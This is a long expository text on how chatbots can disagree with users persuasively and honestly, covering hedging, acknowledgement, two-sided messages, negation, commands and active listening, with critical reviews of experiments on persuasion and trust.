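Dropping the objection is a poor option when the user is wrong about something important. Suppose a user asks how to get antibiotics for a cold, because antibiotics always cure their colds. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so the chatbot has no real doubt that the user is mistaken. A courteous reply might be:

> I think antibiotics might not be that helpful for a cold.

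Saying that antibiotics "might not" work misstates the model's confidence, even if its developers intended only courtesy. Similar politeness misleads nobody when a passenger says "I think you're in my seat," because the passenger can show the ticket. The chatbot's user, however, has little besides the wording to judge how sure the chatbot is, and knows that chatbots make mistakes. A user with a bad cold could reasonably conclude that antibiotics might work, and that may seem reason enough to try them.

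"I think" is less of a problem than "might". In Oba and Berger's article-choice study, the similar phrase "I believe" did not reduce persuasion. However, when the chatbot is stating a settled fact, "I think" makes it sound like an opinion, which the user can weigh against their own.

The wording can be soft without a hedge on the main claim. Britt, Durik and colleagues (2008), in *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments*, argue that hedges can hinder persuasion when they are attached to statements of data, which is a reason to keep them away from the facts about viruses. The reply could instead be:

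> It makes sense that antibiotics seem to work, since people usually start to feel better within a week of taking them. Colds come from viruses, though, and antibiotics only act on bacteria, so your cold would have cleared up just as quickly without them. If a doctor prescribed them in the past, you may have had a bacterial infection as well.

This reply acknowledges the user's experience and states the medical fact without a hedge. It uses "may" only for the user's medical history, which the chatbot lacks information about. A chatbot could also show its confidence separately, such as in a percentage beside the reply, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people can find such figures hard to interpret and act on.

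A writer can check each hedge by asking what information would make it unnecessary. The user's medical records could show whether they had a bacterial infection, and the sister's history with the car could show whether skipping the wedding is unfair. Antibiotics don't work against a cold virus whatever the user adds, so the only reason to hedge that claim would be courtesy.

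## Acknowledging the user's side and presenting both sides

The final antibiotics reply opened with an acknowledgement, which is only one way to bring the user's side into a reply. People easily confuse it with three others, which commit the chatbot to different things. In the wedding case they might look like this:

| Move | Example | What the chatbot commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a view | "I understand that missing her wedding feels to you like a fair response to what she did." | Nothing about who is right |
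| Naming shared ground | "We both think that people should ask before they borrow a car." | A belief or aim that it has in common with the user |
| Conceding a point | "You're right that if you go as if nothing had happened, she may do it again." | The truth of a point that counts against its own verdict |
| Presenting both sides | "Some people would say she brought this on herself, and others that a wedding matters far more than a car." | Neither side |

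A chatbot can acknowledge the user's view, name shared ground or concede a point and still disagree, for example by telling the user that skipping a wedding is unfair. If it only presents both sides, it doesn't give the user a judgment.

Acknowledgement, which often takes the form of a paraphrase, doesn't weaken the chatbot's case. The main risk is that the user hears "I understand" as "I agree", so the chatbot should give its verdict soon afterwards. A concession does weaken the case, because it gives the user an argument. It is honest only if the point is good, and a chatbot that concedes bad points to please the user is being deferential. A sentence such as "I agree that your sister should have asked" both names shared ground and concedes that the user has a grievance, which may be one reason why phrases of agreement have such a large coefficient in Yeomans and colleagues' formula.

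### Answering the other side's arguments

Since the 1940s, psychologists have compared one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for their conclusion, with two-sided messages, which also mention arguments against it. A two-sided message still takes a side, unlike a balanced reply. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), a paper about homeopathy, traces this research to Carl Hovland and colleagues, who reported in 1949 on messages about the US war against Japan. The one-sided version was more convincing to people who already agreed with the message, while the two-sided version was more convincing to people who disagreed, as users do when a chatbot contradicts them.

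Much depends on how the speaker handles the opposing argument. Suppose the chatbot mentions that skipping the wedding would show the sister how serious the user is about the car. In a "non-refutational" reply, it doesn't answer that point and says that a wedding happens only once. In a "refutational" reply, it also answers the point by saying that the user could show her the same thing by talking to her.

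Allen and O'Keefe each did meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. According to the homeopathy paper, they found that refutational messages are typically more persuasive than one-sided ones, while non-refutational messages are sometimes less persuasive. Advertising may be an exception, since few experiments have tested refutational advertisements.

If researchers ignore this distinction, the average effect is close to zero. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 experiments on one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants, and found an average correlation of -0.002 between using a two-sided message and persuasion. But results varied widely. Their 95% prediction interval, the range where a new, similar experiment's result would be expected to fall, runs from about -0.58 to 0.57 when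 converted to d, so a two-sided message could be moderately less or moderately more persuasive than a one-sided one.

Non-refutational messages were less persuasive on average, but by no more than about d = 0.10. Knowing the conditions didn't make the results much more predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 average effects under specific conditions, covering many kinds of message, and in 90 of them the prediction interval included both gains and losses in persuasiveness.

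Raising an objection without answering it can make a message less persuasive, because it gives readers a reason for doubt that they may not have thought of. Answering the objection can help persuade readers who had already thought of it, since they would otherwise be arguing silently with the message. Mentioning the other side also makes a speaker seem fair, which seems to matter most when readers don't trust the speaker. A chatbot has an advantage over a leaflet because its user has often just typed the objection, so it can answer that objection without introducing a new doubt.

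In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 adults on a Chinese research platform a false claim that pregnant women should not get the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The one-sided version gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. The two-sided version first acknowledged common worries and then answered them. A label attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission or an unspecified online source.

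Participants who read the two-sided correction were more convinced that pregnant women can safely get the vaccine than those who read the one-sided correction. They also believed the Commission more than DeepSeek or the unspecified source, but the advantage of the two-sided correction did not clearly depend on the source label. However, the two-sided correction answered worries that the one-sided one left out, and these answers may have helped more than the acknowledgement did. Nobody had a conversation with DeepSeek, and the researchers measured belief only after the correction, so some participants may never have believed the false claim.

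### Openness and changed beliefs

Two-sided messages may increase users' openness more than they change users' views. In three studies with 963 people, Xu and Petty (2022), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, found that these messages can make people with strong attitudes more open to the other side. Young, in *People on opposite sides*, describes earlier work in which the advantage over one-sided messages grew the more people held their attitudes on moral grounds. That is encouraging when a user regards skipping the wedding as a matter of principle. But as the homeopathy paper notes, Xu and Petty found these effects only on people's self-reported openness, not on their attitudes.

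The homeopathy experiments measured beliefs directly. Their 1,124 participants were homeopathy supporters, most of whom read two short texts. One described individual studies that had found benefits. The other explained that the evidence as a whole shows that homeopathy is no more effective than a placebo. In the first two experiments, participants were more likely to end up saying that homeopathy doesn't work if they read about the favourable studies first.

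This order mattered only when the researchers asked participants between the texts how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy. People who had just praised the research may have felt inconsistent rejecting its overall conclusion. A chatbot could do the same by asking users to endorse a source before revealing what it concludes, but that would be closer to trapping users than to acknowledging their side. In the third experiment, the researchers also tested a one-sided text that gave only the overall conclusion. The two-sided texts did not change more beliefs than this one.

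Offering to compromise may not increase openness either. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, researchers used language models to produce counterarguments on the issue that mattered most to each of 3,231 people in the UK and the US. People became more open to other views when the counterargument used evidence instead of emotion, and when its tone was respectful. Signalling a willingness to compromise had no clear effect. Conceding a particular point could still help, though, because it is more specific than a general offer to compromise.

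### Chatbots that oppose, agree or stay balanced

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that presented both sides with two that each took one side. The researchers recruited students through Telegram and analysed data from 83 of them. Each student spent about five minutes discussing with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbots used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones.

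The opposing chatbot disagreed with whatever the student said and gave an argument against it. The reinforcing chatbot agreed and added a supporting argument. The balanced chatbot gave one argument for the student's view and one against. All three then asked what the student thought of the reply.

Next, the students discussed the same question by text with a human research assistant, who disagreed with them using scripted arguments and gradually moved towards a consensus. The students then filled in a survey, which included three questions about their trust in the chatbot.

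| Outcome | Opposing chatbot (27 students) | Reinforcing chatbot (27) | Balanced chatbot (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who changed their opinion | 16 (59%) | 9 (33%) | 9 (31%) |
| Average trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 5.17 | 5.49 |
| Replies to the human partner that expressed agreement | 31% | 49% | 39% |
| Replies to the human partner that expressed disagreement | 14% | 12% | 11% |

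Song and colleagues asked students before and after the chat whether they agreed with the statement about economic growth. They sorted the answers into support, opposition and no clear position, and counted any move between categories as a change of opinion. A student who went from "I agree" to "I'm not sure" therefore counted the same as one who switched sides.

A third of the students whose chatbot only agreed with them also changed their opinion. Many students probably had no firm view at the start. Every student used a chatbot, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answer without one. Song and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to topics tied to politics, religion or identity.

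The experiment had too few students to estimate the opposing chatbot's effect precisely. The gap between the opposing and balanced groups was 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 53. If one fewer student in the opposing group had changed their opinion, the gap would not have been statistically significant. The gap between the opposing and reinforcing groups was not significant, although the paper's summary table lists it as significant. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that a chatbot changes more opinions by opposing students than by presenting both sides.

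The evidence on trust is stronger. Students rated the opposing chatbot lower on trust than the balanced one (d of about 1.3) and the reinforcing one (about 0.8), and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. However, two of the three trust questions asked whether the chatbot's advice seemed impartial or objective. The opposing chatbot was instructed to disagree with everything, so it was not impartial, and its low score may partly reflect good judgement by the students. It also switched sides if a student came to agree with it, and two students complained that its opinions were inconsistent.

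The opposing chatbot's standard opening was "I understand, but I disagree, because". Although this formally acknowledges the student's view, students trusted this chatbot least. Song and colleagues didn't test a version without the phrase, so it may have helped a little. But a stock "I understand" doesn't show that the chatbot understood anything specific the student said.

The students' later replies suggest that a chatbot's manner can carry over into conversations with people. Only the difference between the reinforcing and opposing groups was statistically significant, and even that is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated the 502 replies as independent, although each student wrote about six.

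### Infobot and conspiracy believers

Balance might especially appeal to people who think that other sources hide their side. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tested this with Infobot, a simple chatbot for browsing the news. Infobot showed eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four led to mainstream articles that favoured climate action, and four led to "alternative" articles, some of which alleged a secret agenda. Users chose at least four headlines and read a short summary of each article.

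The first experiment included 177 US adults who scored either very high or very low on a questionnaire about conspiracy theories in general. The high scorers trusted Infobot more, rating it 5.48 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.39 among the low scorers. Dubey and colleagues had expected the opposite. The high scorers were also keener to use such a chatbot again (5.86 compared with 4.05).

But these believers were no less likely than the others to accept that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have contradicted their views. For the second experiment, Dubey and colleagues selected 58 people by their belief in conspiracy theories specifically about climate change. Believers again trusted Infobot more (5.54 compared with 4.54).

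These results don't show that balance caused the trust. Everyone used the same balanced chatbot, and the researchers compared believers with the other participants. The two groups also differed in other ways. In the first experiment, for example, about half of the believers were aged 26 to 40, compared with 17% of the others. Believers might have given any news chatbot higher ratings. The introduction also told participants that news chatbots present a balanced selection, which may have influenced their answers.

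The experiments also don't show that anyone became more open to the other side. Dubey and colleagues didn't measure whether beliefs changed. In the first experiment, both groups picked a similar mix of articles, but believers spent less time on three of the four mainstream summaries. On one of these, believers averaged 13 seconds and the other group averaged 30. Believers also spent less time on one of the alternative summaries, so they may have been reading less carefully in general rather than just skipping what they disagreed with. A survey malfunction prevented the researchers from checking this in the second experiment.

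### False balance

Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, quotes Shreya Dubey on the main objection to Infobot, her team's own chatbot. Dubey warns that the feature that made it appealing could end up "legitimising misinformation". Scientists do not seriously dispute that humans are changing the climate, but four headlines on each side suggest that they are evenly divided, even if every article summary is accurate.

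The reply to this objection is that a chatbot can acknowledge a view without giving it equal weight. Suppose a user writes that climate change is a hoax because politicians benefit from it. A chatbot could answer:

> You're right that some politicians benefit from how people see climate change, and it makes sense to ask who gains. But the evidence comes from scientists, not politicians. Scientists in rival countries have measured the warming separately, and they agree that people are causing it.

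One approach is to concede what is reasonable in the user's argument and then answer the rest, as in a refutational message. Another is the one used in the homeopathy texts, which acknowledged that some studies had found benefits but also described what the evidence shows as a whole.

However, the believers may have liked the equal weight given to both sides. Dubey and colleagues suggest that people with strong conspiracy beliefs feel that mainstream media leave out their views, and so value a source that includes them. If so, a chatbot that acknowledges their view and then rejects it may not earn the same trust. Researchers could test this by giving some users the same eight articles along with a clear statement of what most climate scientists think, and comparing the ratings.

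Presenting both sides is easier to defend on a question where informed people disagree, such as whether economic growth helps the environment. In the wedding case, a balanced reply wouldn't misrepresent any scientific evidence, but if the chatbot has judged that skipping the wedding is unfair, the reply would hide that judgement from a user who wants to know it.

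## Avoiding negation and commands

A chatbot that gives its verdict instead of presenting both sides can still be more or less blunt about it. The last piece of advice in HEAR, reframing to the positive, discourages words like "not" and "never", but these are only one source of bluntness. To the user who plans to skip their sister's wedding, a chatbot could write:

- "That is not fair." (negation)
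- "I disagree with you about this." (open disagreement)
- "Go to the wedding." (command)
- "Only a spoiled child would miss a wedding over a car." (hostility)

Only "That is not fair" contains a negation. From "I disagree", the user learns that the chatbot has a different view, but not what it thinks of the plan. The command states what the user should do without giving a judgement, while the hostile reply attacks the user's character. A sentence can combine these features. For example, "You should not skip the wedding" is both a command and a negation.

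Users may resist commands because these threaten their freedom, and open disagreement and hostility mainly because these threaten their wish for approval. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that the word "not" matters by itself, since "That is not fair" and "That is unfair" express the same judgement and leave the user equally free. Negations have a negative coefficient in Yeomans and colleagues' formula, but people who often write "not" may be rebutting the other person point by point, and readers may dislike the rebuttals rather than the word.

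### When the reply needs a "not"

Negations are often easy to remove because English has a word for the opposite. "Skipping the wedding would be unfair to your sister" expresses the same judgment as "That is not fair", and the disapproval is still clear.

The verdict becomes unclear when the writer describes only the better option. If a user asks whether it's fair to skip their sister's wedding, "It would be kind to go" sounds positive but doesn't answer the question. The user can agree that going would be kind and still think they don't owe their sister a kindness.

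Facts can get lost in the same way. Suppose a chatbot wants to tell the user with a cold that antibiotics do not work on viruses. Without the "not", this might become:

> Antibiotics work on bacteria.

This is true, but a user who believes that antibiotics cure colds can accept it and assume that they work on viruses too. "Antibiotics work only on bacteria" is clear, but "only" is one of the limiting adverbs that lower a message's predicted receptiveness, and its coefficient is nearly as large as negation's. "Antibiotics are useless against viruses" is clear but sounds harsher than the original. If the user could agree with every sentence of a reply and still ask a doctor for antibiotics, the chatbot should put the "not" back.

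### Measuring reactance

Researchers usually measure reactance with a questionnaire. Cox and colleagues took most of theirs from earlier work by Dillard and colleagues. After each chat, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The anger score combines four statements that the message made the participant feel angry, irritated, annoyed or aggravated. The score for threat to freedom includes statements that the message threatened the participant's freedom to choose, or tried to manipulate or pressure them.

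The threat score therefore measures what is supposed to trigger reactance, and the anger score measures part of the response. Neither measures whether people resisted the advice, so Cox and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words how the reply had affected their plans.

### A direct chatbot and a polite one

Each of the 158 participants, all in the US, imagined two situations, one personal (diet, sleep or spending) and one that affected society (travel, water use or voting). In the diet scenario, for example, participants imagined that they had high blood pressure and had resolved to eat better, but now wanted a large fast-food meal. They told the chatbot about this plan in a short, mostly scripted chat. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote a reply of one or two sentences.

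Participants were randomly assigned a style of reply. The direct chatbot named the wrong behaviour and the right one, with statements such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite chatbot made suggestions, often beginning with phrases like "I respect your choice, but have you considered". A third version used what Cox and colleagues call verbal leakage, in which the chatbot seems to let its real opinion slip and then corrects itself. One such reply began "Hmm, so you're opting for a um, perhaps not the most health-conscious choice" and then suggested a salad.

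| Average rating (1 to 7) | Direct (51 people) | Polite (55) | Verbal leakage (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and reflection | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |

The polite chatbot made participants less angry than the direct one did (d = 0.70), and they rated it as less of a threat to their freedom (d = 0.77) and more persuasive (d = 0.81). The analysis treated each person's two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are, but these three differences are large enough that this hardly matters.

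All of these averages are below 4, the middle of the scale. The direct chatbot did worse than the polite one, but participants who met it denied being angry on average, at least when the plans were imaginary. Those who met the polite chatbot didn't quite agree, on average, that it was persuasive.

The participants' own descriptions show a similar difference. One of the researchers sorted them without knowing which chatbot each person had used. The reply had no effect on the plan in 52% of the answers about the direct chatbot, compared with 27% for the polite one. People said they would change their plan in 11% of the answers about the direct chatbot and 33% of those about the polite one. The verbal leakage chatbot fell in between. One person who had used the direct chatbot showed reactance in Brehm's sense, wanting to watch TV "just to spite the algorithm" despite knowing that its advice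 was correct.

These changes of plan were only imagined, and the scenarios made the chatbot's task easier. Unlike the user who plans to skip the wedding, the imaginary person in all six scenarios had already decided to follow the recommendation, so the chatbot was only reminding them of their own goal.

### Other differences between the replies

The polite chatbot's results shouldn't be credited to the absence of "not", because its replies also hedged, asked questions and told people that the choice was theirs. They could include reasons, such as the health benefits of a meal, while GPT-4o didn't need to give any under the direct chatbot's instructions. Any of these differences could have reduced anger or made the advice more convincing.

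The polite chatbot may also have disagreed less clearly. Its instructions were to ultimately tell users not to go ahead with their plan, but none of the paper's four example polite replies states that the plan is a bad idea. They only recommend something else, as "It would be kind to go" does in the wedding case. Some participants may have been less angry because they hardly noticed the disagreement.

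Researchers could test negation more fairly by showing one group "Skipping the wedding would be unfair" and another "Skipping the wedding would not be fair", with the rest of the reply identical. To test commands, they could add "You should go" to the reply for half of each group.

The results for verbal leakage suggest that avoiding commands is not enough, because users can still hear contempt in a hedged sentence. The paper's examples of this style never use "you should" and hedge often, but the chatbot that used it caused about as much anger as the direct one. Some participants found it funny or compared it to a sarcastic friend, while others called it "snarky" or "rude".

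Commands may also be more acceptable on some subjects than on others. The direct chatbot was less persuasive about societal matters than about personal ones (2.39 vs. 2.84). It also caused more anger when discussing societal matters (2.63 vs. 2.26), though this difference could be due to chance. One participant objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

It may be possible to keep a command and still respect the user's freedom. Cox and colleagues describe research by Carpenter and Pascual, who compared direct requests, polite requests, and direct requests followed by a reminder that the person was free to refuse. People found the requests with the reminder less threatening than either of the others, and were more likely to comply. A chatbot could do something similar:

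> Skipping the wedding would be unfair to your sister, and I think you should go. It's your decision, though.

This is clearer than most of the polite chatbot's suggestions. But Carpenter and Pascual studied requests, and someone happy to do a favour may be less willing to accept that they are being unfair.

### Polite replies can be boring

Participants found the polite chatbot less surprising than either of the others. Many of their comments were favourable, but some participants called it "bland", "generic" or "monotone", and one expected to forget what it had suggested. A few wanted it to be firmer, and several found it condescending, including one who thought it sounded like a parent.

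Cox and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping users engaged, but participants' ratings provide only limited support for it. Participants rated the three chatbots about the same on whether the message had grabbed their attention and made them stop and think. The polite chatbot was also the most persuasive, so any boredom it caused did not seem to do much harm in a single exchange.

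Boredom could become a bigger problem the longer people use such a system. Someone who reads "have you considered" every evening may stop reading the rest of the sentence. Verbal leakage might lose its effect even faster, since a slip of the tongue stops being surprising if it happens in every reply. Each participant had two short chats, too few to test either possibility.

### Adding "you're wrong" to a conversation

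Open disagreement doesn't require the word "not", as in "You're wrong" or "I disagree", but it is rare in conversation. People usually take longer to disagree than to agree, and they often start with some form of agreement, as in "Oh yes... but". This makes the effects of open disagreement hard to observe, so Concannon, Healey and Purver (2015, *Shifting Opinions*) artificially added it to people's conversations.

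In one experiment, 72 people, most of whom knew their partner, chatted by text in pairs. Each pair had half an hour to decide which of three passengers should jump from a falling hot-air balloon to save the other two. In 12 of the pairs, software inserted "you're wrong", "I disagree", "no" or "but" at the start of every fourth message from each person, and only the partner saw the added words. Another 12 pairs got "you're right", "I agree", "yes" or "and" instead. The remaining 12 saw each other's messages unchanged.

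Pairs with inserted disagreement asked for clarification 50 times in total, compared with 13 times with inserted agreement and 10 times without insertions. They also deleted slightly more as they typed, about 7.5 keystrokes per message compared with 7.0 in the other groups. They began 10 of their own messages with "I agree", compared with 2 in the pairs without insertions. Concannon and colleagues suggest that people were trying to repair the social damage, but these numbers are small.

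Much of the confusion arose because the software inserted the phrases at random. One participant was listing reasons to save a doctor and typed "cures cancer", but the partner received "you're wrong cures cancer". The software also inserted agreement at random, but this seldom looked out of place, since "yes cures cancer" makes sense. Users would be much less puzzled by a chatbot that wrote "I disagree" when it actually disagreed.

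The median participant changed position 6 times with inserted disagreement, 7.5 times without insertions and 11 times with inserted agreement. Moving from "undecided" to wanting to save a particular passenger counted as a change, so the measure reflects how many options people considered rather than whether anyone persuaded them. Concannon and colleagues had thought that disagreement might also lead people to change position more often. They think the blunt phrases may have discouraged further discussion.

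A chatbot can usually leave out announcements like "I disagree" easily. If a user plans to skip a wedding and the chatbot says that would be unfair, the user already knows it disagrees, and the announcement gives them no further reason to change their mind.

### Combative chatbots

Outright hostility seems to make people focus on defending themselves. 류 (2024) summarizes an experiment by Tanprasert, Fels and colleagues in a seminar presentation that shares the title of their 2024 paper, *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube*. The 36 US participants watched videos that supported their own views on tipping and on online meetings, then debated each topic with a chatbot that took the other side. A persuasive version explained the advantages of its position and showed understanding for the user's. A combative version attacked the user relentlessly and emphasized their differences.

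Debating the chatbots had no statistically significant effect on participants' positions, although such a small experiment could easily miss a modest effect. But participants who debated the persuasive chatbot mostly weighed the strength of its arguments, while those who debated the combative one worked on strengthening their own. Participants also found the combative chatbot less likeable and complained that it seemed to argue for the sake of arguing. Its style included far more than negation, so these results are evidence against hostility rather than against negation itself. The blunt political chatbot in Hruschka and Appel's experiments did make people's views less extreme, so bluntness doesn't always prevent persuasion.

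A master's thesis, *The Role of Communication Style in Argument Quality Rating Across Political Lines*, found a similar effect on how people judge arguments. In its experiment, 51 people chatted with a chatbot that opposed their view of climate change. They rated its arguments lower when its style was meant to frustrate their psychological needs than when it was neutral or supportive. This suggests that people can judge a chatbot's arguments fairly even if it isn't especially warm, as long as it isn't unpleasant. But with about 17 people per style, the experiment could not have detected a small benefit of warmth.

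Some people want a chatbot to keep challenging them. In *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*, Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 144 undergraduates prepare debate arguments with two chatbots that acted as fellow students. Both chatbots were meant to disagree productively. One also had to follow detailed rules throughout, such as changing its position when the evidence was compelling. The other had no such rules and would stop pushing back if a student asked it to.

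Students who valued control liked being able to end the argument. Those who wanted an intellectual challenge preferred the chatbot that followed the rules, and said it made them more creative. Tanprasert and colleagues also told some students how the chatbots were designed to behave, thinking that people might accept disagreement more easily if they knew the chatbot was playing devil's advocate. Instead, these students thought less of the chatbots' abilities.

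A user's freedom therefore depends both on whether a reply contains "you should" and on how the chatbot responds when the user wants to end the discussion. If the user writes that they have made up their mind about the wedding and don't want to discuss it any more, the chatbot can drop the subject without taking back its opinion.

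## Paraphrasing and asking questions

A chatbot can word its judgment gently and still misunderstand the user's situation. If a user plans to skip their sister's wedding because she took their car, for example, the chatbot can restate what the user wrote and ask questions to find out what else happened and what bothers the user most.

### Active listening in text

Psychologists use the term active listening for behaviours that show non-judgemental interest in what someone says. *Listening to Understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) divides "high-quality listening" into attention, comprehension and positive intention. Listeners show attention with eye contact, nods and sounds like "uh-huh", and comprehension with accurate paraphrases and clarifying questions. Positive intention means respecting the speaker and wanting to understand them whatever they say, and listeners convey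 it with a warm voice, smiles and encouraging words.

Most of this disappears in a text chat, which leaves paraphrases, questions and encouraging words. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a social chatbot that used some of these when people mentioned a personal problem. It asked questions such as "When did you start feeling this way?" and offered replies like "I see, that sounds difficult." Unlike a paraphrase, which has to fit the particular message, those replies would suit almost any problem.

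Suppose the user writes:

> I'm not going to my sister's wedding. She took my car without asking, and when I complained she laughed.

The chatbot could restate this or ask about it in several ways:

| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Accurate paraphrase | "So she used your car without permission, and then she didn't take you seriously when you objected. Is that right?" |
| Parroting | "You're not going to your sister's wedding because she took your car without asking and laughed when you complained." |
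| Slanted restatement | "So you would miss your sister's wedding because of a car." |
| Question that seeks information | "Has she done anything like this before?" |
| Leading question | "Don't you think you'll regret missing her wedding?" |

Parroting shows only that the chatbot received the message, which the user never doubted. The accurate paraphrase includes a guess at what the laugh meant to the user, which the user can correct before the chatbot gives a verdict. The slanted restatement leaves out the laugh, so the plan sounds sillier than it is. A restatement can also slant in the user's favour, as in "So your sister stole from you and then humiliated you." The user may enjoy that more than an accurate paraphrase, but it exaggerates the grievance they described.

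A writer can tell the two kinds of question apart by asking whether any answer would change the reply. For example, the chatbot might judge the plan less harshly if it learns that the sister has been taking the car for years. "Don't you think you'll regret missing her wedding?" has only one welcome answer, so it is an argument phrased as a question. It resembles the cross-examining questions that lower a reply's score on Isley and colleagues' measure.

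None of the five examples tells the user that the plan is unfair, although the slanted and leading ones hint at it. A chatbot that paraphrases and asks still has to disagree at some point. If the user answers that this was the first time, the chatbot could write:

> Then I can see why the laugh stung, since you were expecting an apology. I still think it would be unfair to skip the wedding over something she did once. You could tell her before the day that it hurt you.

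### How being heard might moderate a view

Itzchakov and colleagues propose that good listening can soften a person's view even if the listener never argues. People in a disagreement often feel that the other person threatens their self-worth or worldview, so they defend themselves. A listener who shows understanding without judging makes the speaker feel comfortable and connected, which the researchers call positivity resonance.

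Speakers who feel accepted have less need to protect their image, so they are freer to examine their own view and may notice its limits or contradictions. The wedding user might say that relatives should never treat each other with contempt, and then realize that the sister could see an empty chair as contempt. Itzchakov and colleagues call this closer examination self-insight. In the last step, the speaker moves to a more moderate position without the listener having to supply any arguments.

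The easiest step to doubt is that examining a view leads people to moderate it. People who think harder about a grievance may find more reasons for it, and ten minutes of describing the sister's behaviour to a sympathetic listener could simply be practice at making the case against her.

People could also moderate their views for reasons other than self-examination. Itzchakov and colleagues mention that speakers may feel they owe the listener something in return for the attention. Such a change would happen whether or not the listener was right. The researchers warn that a good listener with racist views might draw people towards those views.

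### Experiments with trained listeners

Itzchakov and colleagues tested their account in four experiments in Israel. In the first, 310 people watched a short video of a woman listening to a colleague she disagreed with about hiring someone, and imagined being the colleague. They reported more connection when the woman paraphrased and paid close attention than when she mostly stayed silent or checked her phone.

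The other three experiments used live Zoom conversations. Students read about a policy, gave their opinion and wrote a short essay explaining it. A few days later, each talked for ten minutes with a listener who supposedly held the opposite opinion. The listeners were research assistants with about 15 hours of training, and they presented no counterarguments.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to high-quality or moderate listening. The high-quality listeners kept eye contact, had an open posture and summarized the student's view at least once, with words like "I want to make sure I understand". The moderate listeners reacted little and seemed distracted at least once.

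The first live experiment, with 170 students, was about returning undocumented immigrants to Sudan. Students with a high-quality listener thought their opinion was closer to the listener's (2.46 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.73). The last two experiments also measured how extreme opinions were, as the distance from the middle of a 9-point scale. One, with 195 students, was about COVID-19 vaccination cards. The other, a preregistered experiment with 241 students, was about universal basic income.

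| Average score | Vaccination cards, high-quality | Vaccination cards, moderate | Basic income, high-quality | Basic income, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with the listener (1 to 9) | 7.62 | 6.22 | 7.34 | 5.32 |
| Self-insight (1 to 9) | 5.79 | 4.19 | 5.60 | 3.22 |
| Extremity before the talk (0 to 4) | 2.69 | 2.86 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Extremity after the talk (0 to 4) | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
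| How much the talk changed my view (1 to 9) | 2.99 | 2.32 | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| How much I changed the listener's view (1 to 9) | 3.48 | 3.02 | 4.87 | 3.78 |

In both experiments, students' opinions became less extreme after high-quality listening, by 0.37 and 0.31 points, though the students didn't switch sides. Opinions became slightly more extreme after moderate listening, but those increases could be due to chance. The difference between the effects of the two kinds of listening was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations of the students' starting scores.

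Listening had much larger effects on feelings. Connection differed by about one standard deviation for vaccination cards and 1.45 for basic income. Students in the basic income experiment were far more willing to talk to a high-quality listener again (d = 1.12). But they were only slightly more inclined to be open-minded in general, for example by being comfortable with a spouse who held the opposite opinion (d = 0.28).

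These results support the proposed chain of steps without proving it. Students who felt more connected reported more self-insight, and those who reported more self-insight ended up with less extreme views. But the researchers varied only the listening, so they can't show that connection caused the self-insight or that self-insight made the views less extreme.

It is also unclear which students changed their opinions. In both experiments, the drop in extremity was clearest among students who had called themselves neutral or ambivalent, and there was no clear effect among opponents of the policy. But in the basic income experiment, listening had a larger effect on students whose ratings started further from the middle. The groups were too small to resolve this conflict.

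These listeners differ from chatbots in ways that make the results hard to apply. Their eye contact and posture changed along with the summaries, so the effect of paraphrasing alone is unknown. The moderate listener sometimes seemed distracted, which a chatbot rarely does, and part of the gap may come from the harm distraction does. Most importantly, the listeners disagreed at the start and then kept quiet about it, whereas a chatbot that thinks a plan is unfair has to give its reasons. Students rated the talks as not much like a typical disagreement (1.95 and 2.47 on a 5-point scale).

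Good listening can accompany a change in views when both people talk. In *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, Moin and colleagues (2025) studied 320 delegates from 86 countries. Participants who took six hours of listening training and then discussed a subject on which they strongly disagreed reported more closeness and showed some change in attitudes. But in *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, where people talked about their strengths of character, training had only small effects on listening and connection. This may be less of an obstacle for a chatbot, which can follow listening instructions in every conversation.

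### Whether listening makes an argument more persuasive

*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a chatbot's task, in which the listener also makes a case. Professional political canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the US about unauthorized immigration. For each conversation, canvassers were randomly assigned to tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, to listen to the participant's opinions in a high-quality, non-judgemental way, to do both, or to do neither.

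The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the changes were still there five weeks later. The story was just as persuasive without high-quality listening. The experiment was preregistered and several times larger than either of Itzchakov and colleagues' experiments on extremity.

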